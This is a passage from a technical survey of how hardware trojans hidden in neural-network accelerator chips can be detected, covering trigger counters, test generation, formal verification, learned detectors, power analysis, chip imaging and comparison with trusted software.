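a little over eight minutes. A simulator that reproduces every clock cycle has to work through $501 \times 10^8$, or about $5 \times 10^{10}$, cycles to reach the same point. If it managed 10,000 cycles a second, the simulation would take 58 days.

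The MNIST accelerator needs only about 136 cycles per image, so a million images take 1.4 seconds on the board and less than four hours in the same simulator. Whether simulation can reach a given count therefore depends heavily on the network. A formal search limited to a fixed number of clock cycles also cannot reach a count that takes more cycles than its limit.

Running the board for longer helps only up to a point. For the CIFAR-10 accelerator, the longest waits are:

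| Flip-flops in the counter | Inferences | Time on the board | Clock cycles to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 million | 8.8 minutes | $5.3 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 6.2 days | $5.4 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 40 | 1.10 trillion | 17.5 years | $5.5 \times 10^{16}$ |

A buyer could reasonably run a sample chip for a week and rule out a trigger set to nearly any count that 30 flip-flops can hold, provided the payload visibly changes the answers. A 40-bit counter would not finish during any practical test, but if it started from zero, it could also fail to finish within the product's lifetime. An attacker who wants the chip to fail during its working life has to choose a smaller count, and if the device runs all day, a test on a faster board may reach that count first.

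## Finding a trigger in the design before manufacture

An engineer with the design files can examine a trigger's counter without waiting for it to reach its limit. The counter's flip-flops are in the netlist, and software can set them to any value or trace what they affect. Finding the malicious gates is difficult because a netlist can contain millions of gates, and the malicious ones look like the rest.

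Analysing the design files cannot expose a trojan that a foundry adds later. To find one inserted before manufacture, the engineer has to analyse the files that contain it. Ahmed and colleagues inserted FINN-Tro while the compiler was generating the hardware code for the last layer and left the trained model and its weights unchanged, so only the generated code contains the trojan.

### Tests that produce rare values

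Many triggers read signals that rarely take one of their two values. *MERO* ("multiple excitation of rare occurrence"), by Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, uses this to choose test inputs. The method first simulates the clean netlist with 100,000 random inputs and counts a signal's value as rare if it occurs for no more than 20% of them. On average, about a quarter of the signals in the paper's eight test circuits had a rare value.

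The method then looks for inputs that produce many rare values at once. It goes through the random inputs, starting with those that produce the most rare values, and flips their bits one at a time, keeping each flip that increases the number. It stops when every rare value has occurred at least $N$ times. Most of the experiments used $N = 1{,}000$.

None of the tests targets a particular trigger, because there are too many candidates. A small circuit with 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers with up to four inputs. Instead, the method relies on coincidence. Suppose a trigger needs rare values on $q$ independent signals, which occur with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_q$. If the first signal takes its rare value $N$ times during the tests, the expected number of firings is about

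$$S = N\,p_2\,p_3\cdots p_q.$$

With $N = 1{,}000$ and a probability of 0.1 for each signal, this gives 100 firings for a trigger with two signals, one for a trigger with four, and 0.01 for a trigger with six. MERO's tests should do somewhat better, because the formula assumes random inputs and MERO favours inputs that produce many rare values.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared three sets of tests on simulated trojans with randomly chosen triggers. The averages over the eight circuits were:

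| Tests | Two signals: fired | Two signals: wrong output | Four signals: fired | Four signals: wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for manufacturing defects | 74.56% | 58.14% | 19.69% | 13.37% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 98.84% | 88.15% | 88.73% | 72.30% |
| MERO | 99.39% | 93.99% | 93.50% | 82.78% |

MERO needed about 14,500 inputs on average, 85% fewer than the random set. Some triggers fired without causing a wrong output because the changed value never reached a point where a tester could see it. A changed activation in a neural network can disappear the same way, for instance when a later layer keeps only the largest of four values.

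The random inputs did nearly as well because many of these triggers were not very rare. If four independent signals each take their rare value for 20% of inputs, all four do so together once in 625 inputs on average, so 100,000 random inputs would fire such a trigger about 160 times. A comparator for 32 evenly distributed bits is much harder to fire. None of its bits has a rare value, so MERO builds no tests for them, and by the formula the trigger would fire less than once in a million runs of the method. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend MERO for small trojans with few trigger inputs and suggest power measurements for larger ones.

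The tests also included triggers with counters that advance whenever two rare values coincide. MERO fired 98.64% of the triggers without a counter and 92.57% of those with 32 states, while the random inputs fired 98.07% and 82.32%, respectively. In the hardest circuit, the random inputs fired fewer than half of the 32-state triggers, and MERO fired about 80%.

These counters never return to an earlier state. Chakraborty and colleagues expect similar results for other state machines without loops, but warn that a loop could change the results. The machine that requires A, B and C in direct succession has loops, since a wrong input returns it to Start. The test set is also too short to trigger a counter set to a million inferences.

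A trigger on a hidden pin is easy to fire in simulation if the netlist lists the pin as an input, because random tests set it to 1 half of the time. The engineer then only needs correct outputs to compare with the results. MERO does not improve on random tests here, since it targets rare values and neither value of the pin is rare.

The largest circuit in the experiments had 6,500 signals, and producing the tests took 13.5 hours on average on a dual-core workstation, including checking which simulated triggers were possible. An accelerator is much larger, and an input image affects its last layers only after millions of multiplications. Scan chains would help, because they let an engineer load values directly into the later layers. The experiments with sequential circuits assumed such access.

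### Circuitry that has no effect during the tests

In the cat-and-horse example, suppose $t$ stays at 0 in every test. The first multiplexer's output then always equals $z_3$, so replacing the multiplexer with a wire from $z_3$ would give the same results. Unused circuit identification (UCI) looks for such parts. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a search for circuitry that does not affect the outputs during verification tests.

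In this example, UCI would flag both multiplexers as long as $t$ never becomes 1 during the tests, whether a pin, a comparator or a counter drives it. If $t$ does become 1, the multiplexers no longer look unused, but the engineer can find the swapped scores.

VeriTrust also works from the tests but looks for the trigger. It analyses the states that the tests did not cover. In this example, the tests covered only states with $t = 0$, where the final cat score can be computed without $t$ or the horse score. VeriTrust treats inputs as suspicious if all the test results can be explained without them.

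Both methods are weak because ordinary circuits also contain logic for situations that seldom arise. For example, an adder with a 16-bit signed output can represent sums up to 32,767. Designers often add gates that replace a larger sum with this maximum, so that it does not wrap around to a negative number. If no test photograph produces a sum that large, these overflow gates look useless, as a trojan's gates do.

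An engineer can clear the overflow gates of suspicion by writing a test that makes the adder overflow and checking that the result is 32,767. This works because the specification describes when the gates should act. Nobody can write such a test for the trojan's multiplexers, because nothing in the specification calls for swapping cat and horse. Clearing every false alarm this way can take a lot of work if the original tests were poor.

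### FANCI's control value

FANCI does not use tests. It calculates how much influence each input has on a signal. Let $f$ be a signal that gates compute from $q$ input bits. The control value of input $x_i$ is the share of settings of the other inputs for which changing $x_i$ changes $f$:

$$c_i = \frac{\text{number of settings with } f(x_i=0) \ne f(x_i=1)}{2^{q-1}}.$$

For an AND gate with $q$ inputs, changing one input changes the output only if all the others are 1. That is one setting out of $2^{q-1}$, so

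$$c_i = 2^{-(q-1)}.$$

In a multiplexer with data inputs $a$ and $b$, by contrast, changing the select wire changes the output whenever $a \ne b$, which is true for two of the four possible input pairs. The select wire's control value is therefore $1/2$.

| Wire | Signal it affects | Control value |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden pin in the cat-and-horse example | One bit of a score | 1/2 |
| Hidden pin in *Hu-Fu* | One bit of a product | 1/2 |
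| One bit of an 8-bit comparison | The comparator's output | 1 in 128 |
| One bit of a 20-bit counter | The signal for "count equals $N$" | 1 in 524,288 |
| One bit of a 32-bit comparison | The comparator's output | 1 in 2.1 billion |

A search for low control values therefore flags a wide comparison but misses a bit trigger. An exact calculation for the 32-bit comparison would require testing each input under 2.1 billion settings of the other inputs, but a sample of several thousand random settings is enough to raise suspicion. If changing the input never changes the output in that sample, its control value is probably very low.

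FANCI counts every setting equally, including those that rarely occur in a running network. It therefore doesn't capture the rarity of HAMLOCK's trigger, which comes from the altered weights. The one-neuron version reads a single sign bit, so there is no wide comparison for FANCI to find. The three-neuron version compares three eight-bit exponents with thresholds. If each threshold were 127, for example, the comparison would depend only on the top bit of each exponent, and each top bit would have a control value of $1/4$.

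False alarms have different causes here than in test-based methods. Adding two random signed numbers of equal length causes overflow about a quarter of the time, so overflow is not rare by FANCI's measure. An address decoder is more likely to raise an alarm. In a circuit that detects the 32-bit address of one control register, each address bit has the same control value as a bit of a 32-bit trigger. Accelerators also count rows and channels and compare the counts with fixed limits, much as a counter trigger does.

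Comparing the lists of circuits that different methods flag can help identify a trigger. Ordinary tests write to the control registers, so UCI should not flag an address decoder as unused even when FANCI flags it. A 32-bit trigger that never fires during the tests should appear on both lists, but a hidden pin's multiplexers appear only on UCI's. Duque Antón and colleagues report that later work found trojans that UCI can miss, and others with complex sequential triggers that VeriTrust and FANCI miss.

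### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification checks a property, which is a statement that must always be true, instead of running individual tests. In the cat-and-horse example, the property could be that the final cat score equals $z_3$ in every clock cycle. A program called a solver searches for input values that break the property. It returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists within the range it searched.

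Rarity alone does not stop a solver from finding a trigger combination. To fire a 32-bit comparator, the solver can work backwards from the comparator's output. Every AND gate has to output 1, which immediately determines all 32 bits.

Finding an image that produces the trigger bits is harder if they are activations deep inside the network, because the solver has to handle all the multiplications before them. An engineer can avoid this by checking the last part of the circuit separately and letting the activations that enter it take any value. The counterexample may contain activations that no image can produce, but it still reveals the gates that alter the score, because the property would hold for those activations too in a clean circuit.

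A solver can check a hidden pin in the same way. One clock cycle is enough, and the counterexample has the pin set to 1. Sequential triggers are harder because the solver has to check many consecutive cycles.

The usual approach, bounded model checking, joins copies of the circuit end to end, one for each cycle, and searches all inputs up to a fixed number of cycles $k$. In the CIFAR-10 accelerator, FINN-Tro's counter fires on the fifth image, after about 250,000 cycles. A check with $k = 1{,}000$ would end long before the accelerator had processed its first image, so it would miss the counter, even though it would correctly prove that nothing goes wrong in the first 1,000 cycles.

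An inductive proof removes the limit. Let $P(m)$ mean that the property holds when the circuit's memory contains $m$, and let $m'$ be the contents one cycle later. The solver has to prove two statements:

$$P(m_0), \qquad P(m) \Rightarrow P(m') \text{ for every } m \text{ and every input},$$

where $m_0$ is the state after a reset. Together they show that the property holds forever. If the circuit contains a counter that fires at $N$, the second proof fails. The solver can choose a state in which the count is already about to reach $N$, so one more cycle breaks the property. It makes no difference whether $N$ is five or a trillion.

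However, the solver can also choose states that the chip never reaches. A counter for ten classes needs four flip-flops, which have 16 possible states, but only the values 0 to 9 occur. If the solver starts the counter at 12, it may report a fault that can't happen. The engineer then has to prove separately that the counter never exceeds 9 and add this to the assumptions. The engineer cannot rule out a trojan's count of $N-1$ in this way because the chip does reach it.

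### Two copies with different histories

An engineer may not know which property to state, especially if a purchased block comes with a vague specification. Duque Antón and colleagues use a general property called non-interference, which an accelerator has if its result for one input does not depend on earlier or later inputs. An ordinary image classifier should have this property.

The method compares two copies of the same circuit. Both receive identical inputs, but the solver can choose a different starting state for each, representing a different history. A sequential trigger may be about to fire in one copy and have barely started in the other. The solver reports any signals that differ between the copies. Because the method compares the circuit with itself, the engineer doesn't need a golden reference.

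The method keeps each proof short by grouping the circuit's signals according to how many clock cycles the inputs take to reach them. It first checks that the signals reached within one cycle are equal in both copies. It then assumes they are equal and checks the signals reached one cycle later, repeating this until there are no new signals. The number of checks depends on the number of stages in the circuit, so a trigger with a longer sequence or a higher count doesn't require more checks.

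A timer that starts at reset can escape these checks if its payload changes only signals that the inputs never reach. The method therefore ends by listing every signal the checks did not cover. Duque Antón and colleagues report that the method detected all the sequential trojans in the accelerators from Trust-Hub's public collection. Their worked example is an encryption circuit.

Comparing two copies of the circuit does not find combinational triggers. Both copies receive the same inputs, so a trigger that uses a comparator fires in both or in neither, and their outputs agree. The same applies to a hidden pin that the solver treats as an ordinary input. But if the pin sets a latch, the solver can start with the latch at 1 in one copy and 0 in the other, and the difference in their outputs reveals the trojan.

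Using the method on a neural network accelerator would require extra assumptions. If the weights are in memory, the solver could give the two copies different weights, and their answers would differ even without a Trojan. A multiply-accumulate unit could also start with different running totals in the two copies. The engineer would have to require equal weights and start the comparison at the beginning of an image.

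With those assumptions, FINN-Tro should be detectable, because one copy can start with a count of 4 and the other with a count of 1. Ahmed and colleagues have not tried this, and list evaluating verification checkers as future work. The trojan by Warnecke and colleagues, which stores changed weights in its own memory, should also cause a difference if that memory is empty in one copy and loaded in the other.

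### Formal checks on an MNIST circuit

In 2021, Chen and colleagues tried formal verification on trojans in an actual neural network design. The circuit recognises MNIST digits with 99.64% accuracy and has two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers.

One paper divides sequential triggers into rare-value triggers, which wait for unusual signals in the circuit, and time-related triggers, which wait for a time or a count. Its own trigger, an input sequence followed by a wait, combines the two. The paper pairs this trigger with five payloads: four replace image data or weights on their way from memory to the first calculations, and the fifth copies the network's confidential weights to an output.

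To measure the damage, they activated each trojan deliberately and ran 5,000 MNIST images:

| Payload | Accuracy when active |
|---|---|
| None | 99.64% |
| Replace one pixel path | 96.96% |
| Replace about half of the pixel paths | 45.42% |
| Replace all the pixel paths | 11.40% |
| Replace the weight path | 6.32% |
| Leak the weights | 99.64% |

The trojans increased the circuit's area by an average of 0.4% and its power consumption by 0.33%, and did not slow it down. The trigger did not fire in a seven-day random simulation. Even if it had fired, someone checking only the circuit's answers would not have noticed the trojan that leaks weights, because the answers remain correct.

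For the formal checks, Chen and colleagues used JasperGold, a commercial tool from Cadence, to look for forbidden paths through the circuit. One property required data for the calculations to come from memory, so any path that bypassed memory violated it. Another required weights to pass through the calculations before anything derived from them reached an output. The tool found all five trojans, in 0.3 seconds on average, and displayed the forbidden path for each.

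The seven-day simulation and the 0.3-second path check tested different things. The simulation had to make the trigger fire. The path check checks only whether a connection exists, so its result does not depend on the trigger condition or how long that condition takes to occur. For the same reason, it avoids the depth limit of bounded model checking.

This method works only if engineers check the right property. In the cat-and-horse example, all the data come from the proper memory, so the first property would not reveal the swap. An engineer would have to specify that the horse score must not influence the final cat score. *Hu-Fu* is harder to catch with path checks because the trojan drops products without creating a new route for the data. Detecting it would require a property about the sums themselves. Chen and colleagues wrote their properties knowing which trojans were in the circuit,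 and they do not report how many false alarms occur on other clean designs.

They also wrote properties by hand for every operation in the network, to check that each calculation matched its specification. This takes more effort than a path check but would cover payloads that use only the normal paths. It requires a specification detailed enough to define what each operation should compute.

A later study, *Empirical study on security verification and assessment of neural network accelerator* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023), describes six trojans with an overhead of less than 1.5%. Most either succeed in more than 98% of attacks or leak confidential data without disturbing the network's function. The trojans that leak data encode it in the normal output, an improvement the 2021 paper had left for future work. The study again uses formal methods to detect the trojans. It adds a risk assessment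 to help engineers decide which security checks to run first, which is useful when each property takes time to write.

### Detectors that learn from other designs

Machine learning can look for suspicious circuitry without anyone having to write properties. *TROJAN-GUARD* (Thorat, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) turns a design's source code into a graph whose points are signals and operations and whose links show which depends on which. A graph neural network, which updates its description of each point from the points around it, then classifies the whole design as infected or clean.

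The best version of the detector achieved a precision of 98.66% and a recall of 92.30%. Precision is the share of flagged designs that are infected, and recall is the share of infected designs that it flags. Adding layers made the detector worse. Precision fell to 84.8% when the same type of network had five layers instead of two.

The data contained only 51 designs, 40 of them infected, so a program that called every design infected would have a precision of 78% and a recall of 100%. Thorat and colleagues describe a test set of nine infected designs and two clean ones, though they averaged their results over five different splits of the data. The data also included several versions of the same encryption circuit with different trojans. If these versions were divided between the training and test sets, the detector may have had an easier task than it would with an unfamiliar design.

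A buyer is likely to encounter far fewer infected designs. Let $\pi$ be the share of infected designs, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of clean designs that the detector wrongly flags. The precision is

$$\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The published figures imply that $f$ is about 4.6%, or half a false alarm among the 11 clean designs. With so few clean designs, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. If it is 4.6%, precision changes with the share of infected designs as follows:

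| Share of designs infected | Precision |
|---|---|
| 78% (as in the data) | 98.7% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

If one design in a thousand were infected, 49 of every 50 alarms would be false. The detector could still help engineers decide which designs to inspect more closely, but an alarm would be weak evidence of a trojan. The detector also classifies only the design as a whole, so an engineer still has to find the suspicious gates.

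Thorat and colleagues name encryption circuits, serial ports, microcontrollers and processors among their designs, but no neural network circuits. One of their trojans has a sequential trigger, which counts certain processor instructions and fires when the count exceeds 100. They do not report separate results for each kind of trigger.

### Ranking the gates of one netlist

A more recent detector, described in *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026), needs no labelled examples. It rewrites the netlist as an And-Inverter Graph, in which every gate is a two-input AND gate and each connection may invert its bit. It learns which connections are typical of that design, then ranks the gates by how unusual their surroundings are, and the engineer inspects the list from the top.

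A randomly chosen trojan gate ranked above a randomly chosen clean gate 84% of the time, averaged over the individual results for 14 circuits, although the paper's conclusion gives 81%. An engineer who inspects the top-ranked 10% of gates would cover 60% of the trojan gates on average, compared with 10% if the gates were selected at random.

Results varied widely around this average. For the four small combinational circuits, the top 10% contained an average of 56% of the trojan gates, and in one circuit it contained all of them. For the four small sequential circuits, the average was only 18%, and in one it was 10%, no better than chance. The share was much higher for the six larger designs, at a reported 90% in each. This figure is oddly the same for designs that differ in size by a factor of 700, and Popryho and colleagues do not explain why.

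Precision is low in every case because trojan gates are rare. The largest design, a processor with an encryption circuit, has 9.87 million gates in this form, of which 171 belong to trojans. The top 10% of the ranking contains about 154 of those, but they are spread among 987,000 gates, so an engineer would inspect about 6,400 gates for each trojan gate found. In a small circuit with 1,017 gates, the first trojan gate ranked 34th, which is a manageable number to inspect.

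Test circuitry and clock gating, which switches off the clock to idle parts of a chip, can look as unusual as a trigger. The public benchmark circuits contained no test circuitry, so the results do not show how many false alarms it would cause. Popryho and colleagues suggest removing test circuitry from the netlist before the analysis. A separate inspection would then be needed to find a trojan hidden there, such as one behind a private JTAG instruction.

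This evaluation did not include a neural network circuit either. Popryho and colleagues attribute the better results on large designs to the repeated structure in those designs, which makes it clearer what is normal. An accelerator's banks of identical multipliers and adders have even more repetition, so the method might work well there. A bit trigger could still be hard to find, since it adds few gates and the method relies on detecting unusual connections.

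## Finding a trigger in the finished chip

Someone who has only the finished chip cannot search its netlist for suspicious gates. They can measure its power and timing, photograph the silicon, compare its outputs with those of trusted software, or monitor it while it is in use. Measurements and images can reveal a trigger that has never fired, but comparing outputs reveals nothing until the payload acts.

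### Power and delay

A gate draws current when it switches and leaks a little when it does not, so a trojan adds to a chip's power consumption even before it fires. It can also slow the chip down. *LASCA*, a paper on delay measurement, explains that a trigger puts an extra electrical load on the gate whose output it reads, which makes that gate switch more slowly. The payload adds a gate's delay to the path it alters.

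Suppose a tester runs the same image many times on chip $j$ and measures its power each time. Measurement $r$ gives

$$P_{jr} = B + V_j + T + e_{jr},$$

where $B$ is the power the design should draw, $V_j$ is this chip's deviation due to manufacture, $T$ is the trojan's contribution and $e_{jr}$ is measurement noise. Averaging $n$ measurements divides the noise's standard deviation by $\sqrt n$, but $V_j + T$ stays the same.

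Suppose a two-watt chip contains a trojan that draws 2 milliwatts. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 20 milliwatts, averaging 10,000 measurements reduces it to 0.2 milliwatts. But if clean chips typically differ by 40 milliwatts because their transistors are not identical, the trojan's draw is still too small to distinguish from those differences. Measuring more clean chips gives a better estimate of the spread but doesn't reduce it.

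*Trojan Detection Using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, 2007) describes an early method that builds a statistical fingerprint from the power, temperature and electromagnetic emissions of a few chips. Engineers then test those chips invasively to confirm that they contain no trojan, and compare the rest of the batch with the fingerprint. If every chip in the batch contains the trojan, only the invasive test can expose it.

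Some methods avoid the need for a golden chip by sorting chips into groups by their measurements, but this works only if at least one chip is clean. Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine (2017), in *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification*, assume that a trojan affects whole production lots. They place an array of sensors inside the chip to map the supply voltage across its surface, and interpret the map with a model of manufacturing differences. A buyer can't add such sensors to a chip designed without them.

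### Comparing a chip with itself

Comparing two parts of one chip removes the deviation they share. Suppose two identical blocks should each draw power $b$, manufacture multiplies the power of both by $g$, and one block contains a trojan that should draw $t$. The ratio of their power is

$$\frac{g(b+t)}{g\,b} = 1 + \frac tb.$$

The factor $g$ cancels. The trojan is also easier to detect in a block's power than in the whole chip's. If the block draws a hundredth of the chip's power, a trojan that accounts for 0.1% of the total adds 10% to the block's power. Small differences between neighbouring transistors remain, so the ratio is not exactly 1 even on a clean chip. Jain and colleagues describe a method by Hossain and colleagues that divides a circuit into segments and compares the ones that should draw equal power.

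Accelerators contain many identical multipliers and adders, so this approach suits them if the tester can run each one separately on the same data. But a trojan that affects all of them equally cancels out along with $g$. The wire in *Hu-Fu* reaches every adder that drops products, so neighbouring adders might look alike. The circuit that picks the largest logit may have no identical copy to compare it with.

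A tester can also compare a chip with itself at different times, which removes $V_j$. The tester resets the chip, runs one image several times and records the power of each run, then repeats this and averages the power at each position in the sequence. In a clean image classifier, the tenth and eleventh runs should use similar power. A counter changes different bits in the two runs, so their power differs, and averaging makes the difference clearer. Ordinary circuits that count images would cause a difference too, so a difference needs explaining but doesn't prove there is a trojan.

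### What an inactive trigger adds

A bit trigger's wire stays at 0 during normal use, so it adds no switching, but the payload may still add some. In the cat-and-horse example, the two multiplexers pass on new scores for every image, so they switch even though they never swap them. The delay they add may be easier to measure than the power they use.

The gates in a comparator switch as its input data changes. If 32 random bits feed a tree of 31 two-input AND gates, about seven of the gates change their output with each new value. Nearly all of these are in the first two rows, because the gates closer to the final output almost never receive two 1s. A trigger that is very unlikely to fire therefore still draws some power, and the amount depends on the image.

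In a binary counter, the last bit changes at every step, the next at every second step, and so on, for an average of about two bit changes per step. A counter of clock cycles therefore makes about two changes per cycle, while a counter of inferences makes about two per image, which takes about 50,000 cycles on the CIFAR-10 accelerator used for FINN-Tro. Clocking each flip-flop also uses a little power in every cycle, unless the design switches the clock off.

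Experiments on encryption circuits fit this reasoning. Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026), in *PATCH-FFT*, converted power traces into frequency spectra, where circuitry that switches at regular intervals produces peaks. They then trained a neural network to recognise dormant trojans, which are present but have not fired:

| What the dormant trojan contains | Number of trojans | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
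| Counter and code generator that run all the time | 3 | 95.5% to 100% |
| Circuitry for sending a radio signal | 3 | 82.8% to 89.2% |
| Circuitry that alters leakage current | 2 | 77.3% and 88.4% |

Guessing would be right about half the time. The results are good, but the task was easier than a buyer's. For each trojan, Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate detector on traces of that trojan and tested it on other traces from the same board. A buyer does not have labelled traces of an unknown trojan to train on. It is also unclear what they compared, because the paper uses "Trojan-disabled" both for traces with a dormant trojan and for the class in which the detector reports no trojan.

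The experiment imitated differences between chips by scaling the test traces and adding filtered noise. Average accuracy on dormant trojans fell from 89.56% to 84.10% at 15% variation and to 80.42% at 20%. The detector's preprocessing removes the scaling, so nearly all of this loss came from the noise. A real second chip might have a differently shaped spectrum, which the experiment did not test.

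### Predicting normal power

A method from July 2026 learns what clean power traces look like and treats departures from them as suspicious. Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2026), in *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, use a model whose internal state $h$ changes continuously as the power changes:

$$h(t) = h(t_0) + \int_{t_0}^{t} f_\theta(h(s))\,dX(s).$$

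Here $X$ is a smooth curve through the measured power values, and $f_\theta$ is a neural network that determines how $h$ responds to a change in $X$. The model reads 50 measurements and predicts the next one, then moves forward by one measurement and repeats until the end of the trace. If the average squared error exceeds a threshold, the method reports a trojan. The model trains only on clean traces, but setting the threshold also requires some labelled traces from infected circuits.

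The benchmark contains five trojans in an encryption circuit and one in a serial port, all on an FPGA. They add between 0.29% and 4.46% to the circuit's area. There are 10,000 traces for each condition, with 2,500 measurements in each trace. However, the sensitivity results come from clean traces to which Senevirathne and colleagues added random noise as a stand-in for a dormant trojan:

| Noise, as a share of peak power | Reported accuracy for dormant trojans |
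|---|---|
| 1% | 55.7% |
| 2% | 62.5% |
| 3% | 80.2% |
| 4% | 88.3% |
| 5% | 92.2% |

They conclude that a trojan may escape detection if it changes the power by less than 3% of its peak. HAMLOCK's circuitry adds as little as 0.01%, and the FINN-Tro designs were within about half a percent of the clean design's power, so both would probably fall below this limit.

Random noise is a poor substitute for a trojan. It averages out over repeated measurements, whereas a comparator switches the same way each time the tester runs the same image. A counter adds a regular pattern, which a model that predicts the next value might follow without larger errors. Senevirathne and colleagues acknowledge that real trojans may not resemble noise.

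Both papers use the same public dataset but give different accounts of how it was made. *PATCH-FFT* reports one FPGA per benchmark, while the other paper reports traces from two boards. Neither tests a detector on a board absent from its training data, and neither includes a neural network chip.

### Imaging the layers

A laboratory can compare the chip with its intended layout by removing the package, then photographing each layer with an electron microscope and stripping it away to expose the one below. Jain and colleagues note that this kind of reverse engineering gives high-confidence results but leaves the chip unusable.

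Software can do much of the comparison. Jain and colleagues summarise a method by Vashistha and colleagues in which a program learns what each type of gate looks like and flags gates that are not in the trusted layout. Another team proposed filling unused parts of a chip with known gates. Engineers test these gates electrically to confirm that they work, then use images of them to help the program recognise suspicious changes elsewhere.

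A counter should be the easiest trigger to find, because it needs several flip-flops, which are larger than simple gates. A comparator may appear as extra gates in a space that should be empty. A bit trigger may be only an extra wire and a pad, so the laboratory has to photograph the metal layers as well as the transistors. The trigger's firing probability does not affect how easy it is to find in these images. The layout used for comparison must date from before the attack.

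The work is slow and expensive, so a laboratory can open only a few chips. If a share $q$ of the chips contains the trojan, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen samples are all clean is $(1-q)^n$. One sample is enough if every chip contains the trojan, but if only one in ten does, five samples will all be clean 59% of the time. The examination also destroys the chip, so a clean result doesn't prove that the chip in the buyer's product is clean.

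### Laser images of a working chip

Layer-by-layer imaging does not reveal a trojan in an FPGA's configuration, because the silicon looks the same whatever design the user loads. Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021), in *Trojan Awakener*, read the configuration with a laser instead. They stopped the clock and made the supply voltage rise and fall about 80,000 times a second while a laser scanned the back of the chip. Transistors that are on reflect the light differently from those that are off, so the image shows the state of the logic even when nothing is switching. The engineer compares this image with one taken at the same clock cycle when the design was known to be clean.

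The method revealed a change to a single lookup table on each of three FPGAs. On one of them, Krachenfels and colleagues also tried two trojans from a public collection, one that adds six gates and one that contains a counter with 15 states. Both caused clear differences in the images, whereas two images of a clean design showed no differences. The conclusion that no malicious change to an FPGA's configuration stays undetected is much broader than tests of two trojans on one board can support.

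The method doesn't destroy the chip, but it requires some changes to the circuit board. Krachenfels and colleagues removed the larger capacitors that steady the supply voltage, and on two boards they also replaced the voltage regulator. Scanning is also slow. At 3.3 milliseconds per pixel, a million-pixel image takes 55 minutes, and covering a whole FPGA in detail takes many images.

This comparison could expose a trojan loaded after delivery, but not FINN-Tro, because the compiler inserts that trojan before anyone could take a clean reference image. On a chip with a fixed circuit, engineers could instead compare the transistors with the layout file. Krachenfels and colleagues warn that changes confined to the metal wiring may not show in the reflected light, so this method could miss an added trigger wire. They did not test chips with fixed circuits.

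Another laser method looks for extra flip-flops. Jain and colleagues describe how Stern and colleagues make one map while the clock runs, which shows all the flip-flops, and another while alternating 1s and 0s pass through the scan chain, which shows only those in the chain. Flip-flops that appear only on the first map are suspicious. The trojan's designer cannot hide the trojan's flip-flops by adding them to the chain, because the longer chain would fail the factory test. The method needs no clean chip, but it finds only triggers with flip-flops, so it misses a comparator or a plain wire. It also flags any legitimate flip-flops outside the chain.

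### Comparing the device with trusted software

A buyer who knows the network's weights can run the same network in software on a trusted computer and compare its outputs with the chip's. This works best if the network is integer-quantised, meaning its weights and activations are whole numbers, often eight bits long.

Unlike integer sums that fit the number format, sums of 32-bit floating-point numbers can depend on the order of addition, because the computer rounds after each step. For example, $(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000$ gives 0 in that format, while $(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1$ gives 1. An accelerator and a computer can add the same products in different orders, so a tester of a floating-point network has to tolerate small differences, and a payload that changes a score slightly could go unnoticed.

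With integer arithmetic, the software can match the device exactly if it handles rounding and overflow the same way. Every bit should then agree, so a single repeatable difference shows that something is wrong. The cause could be a manufacturing defect or a software bug rather than a trojan, so the tester still has to investigate.

Let $p$ again be the firing probability, and let $v$ be the chance that a firing changes the values being compared. For a trigger without memory, the chance of finding the trojan with $N$ independent images is

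$$1-(1-pv)^N.$$

If the payload swaps two of ten classes and the tester compares only the final answers, $v$ is about 0.2. Comparing all ten logits raises $v$ to nearly 1, because the two swapped scores are rarely equal. With a firing probability $p$ of one in a million, the number of images needed for a 95% chance of detecting the Trojan falls from 15 million to 3 million. Comparing logits doesn't change $p$, so the tester still needs an image that fires the trigger.

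The trojan by Warnecke and colleagues activates whenever the target network runs, so comparing logits exactly should reveal it within a few ordinary images, even if the network classifies them all correctly.

The software supplies the expected result, so the test pictures need no labels. A tester can use random noise, chequerboards or any unlabelled photographs. In a day at 1,995 images a second, the CIFAR-10 accelerator would process about 172 million images. If the software can process them as fast, that gives a 95% chance of firing any trigger whose probability of firing on each image is above about one in 57 million. The 32-bit comparator from earlier would take 75 days to reach the same chance. For a hidden pin, the tester has to drive the pin during the comparison, and for a sequential trigger they have to run the images without resets.

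In *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerators*, Sun, Halak and Kazmierski mention FM-ModComp, which compares hardware with software and changes the network's feature maps (its grids of activations) to make a trojan more likely to fire. They warn that such methods can fail against attacks that use both the weights and the hardware, or that trigger only after a special sequence of answers.

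Scanning the model file cannot replace the comparison, because the file contains the weights but not the trojan's gates. A scanner that runs the model also misses the trojan, because it runs the model on its own computer instead of the chip. For this reason, Amgain and colleagues distinguish black-box tests of the model from black-box tests of the whole device.

| Cause | Scan of the model file | Comparison of logits |
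|---|---|---|
| Model backdoor in the weights | May find it | No difference, because both run the same weights |
| Trojan in the chip, not fired | Cannot find it | No difference |
| Trojan in the chip, fired and changing the logits | Cannot find it | Difference |
| Trojan that leaks weights through a separate output | Cannot find it | No difference |

### Redundant circuits in service

A trigger that never fires during testing may still fire in service, where redundant circuits can catch its effect. Sun and colleagues, at the University of Southampton, first looked for the parts of an accelerator that most need protection. They simulated three small networks that recognise traffic signs and put a trojan into one processing element at a time. Each such element does one kind of calculation for a layer. With the payload active, the share of misclassified images was:

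| Altered element | Images misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 4% to 9% |
| Multiplication in a convolutional, normalisation or fully connected layer | 4% to 14% |
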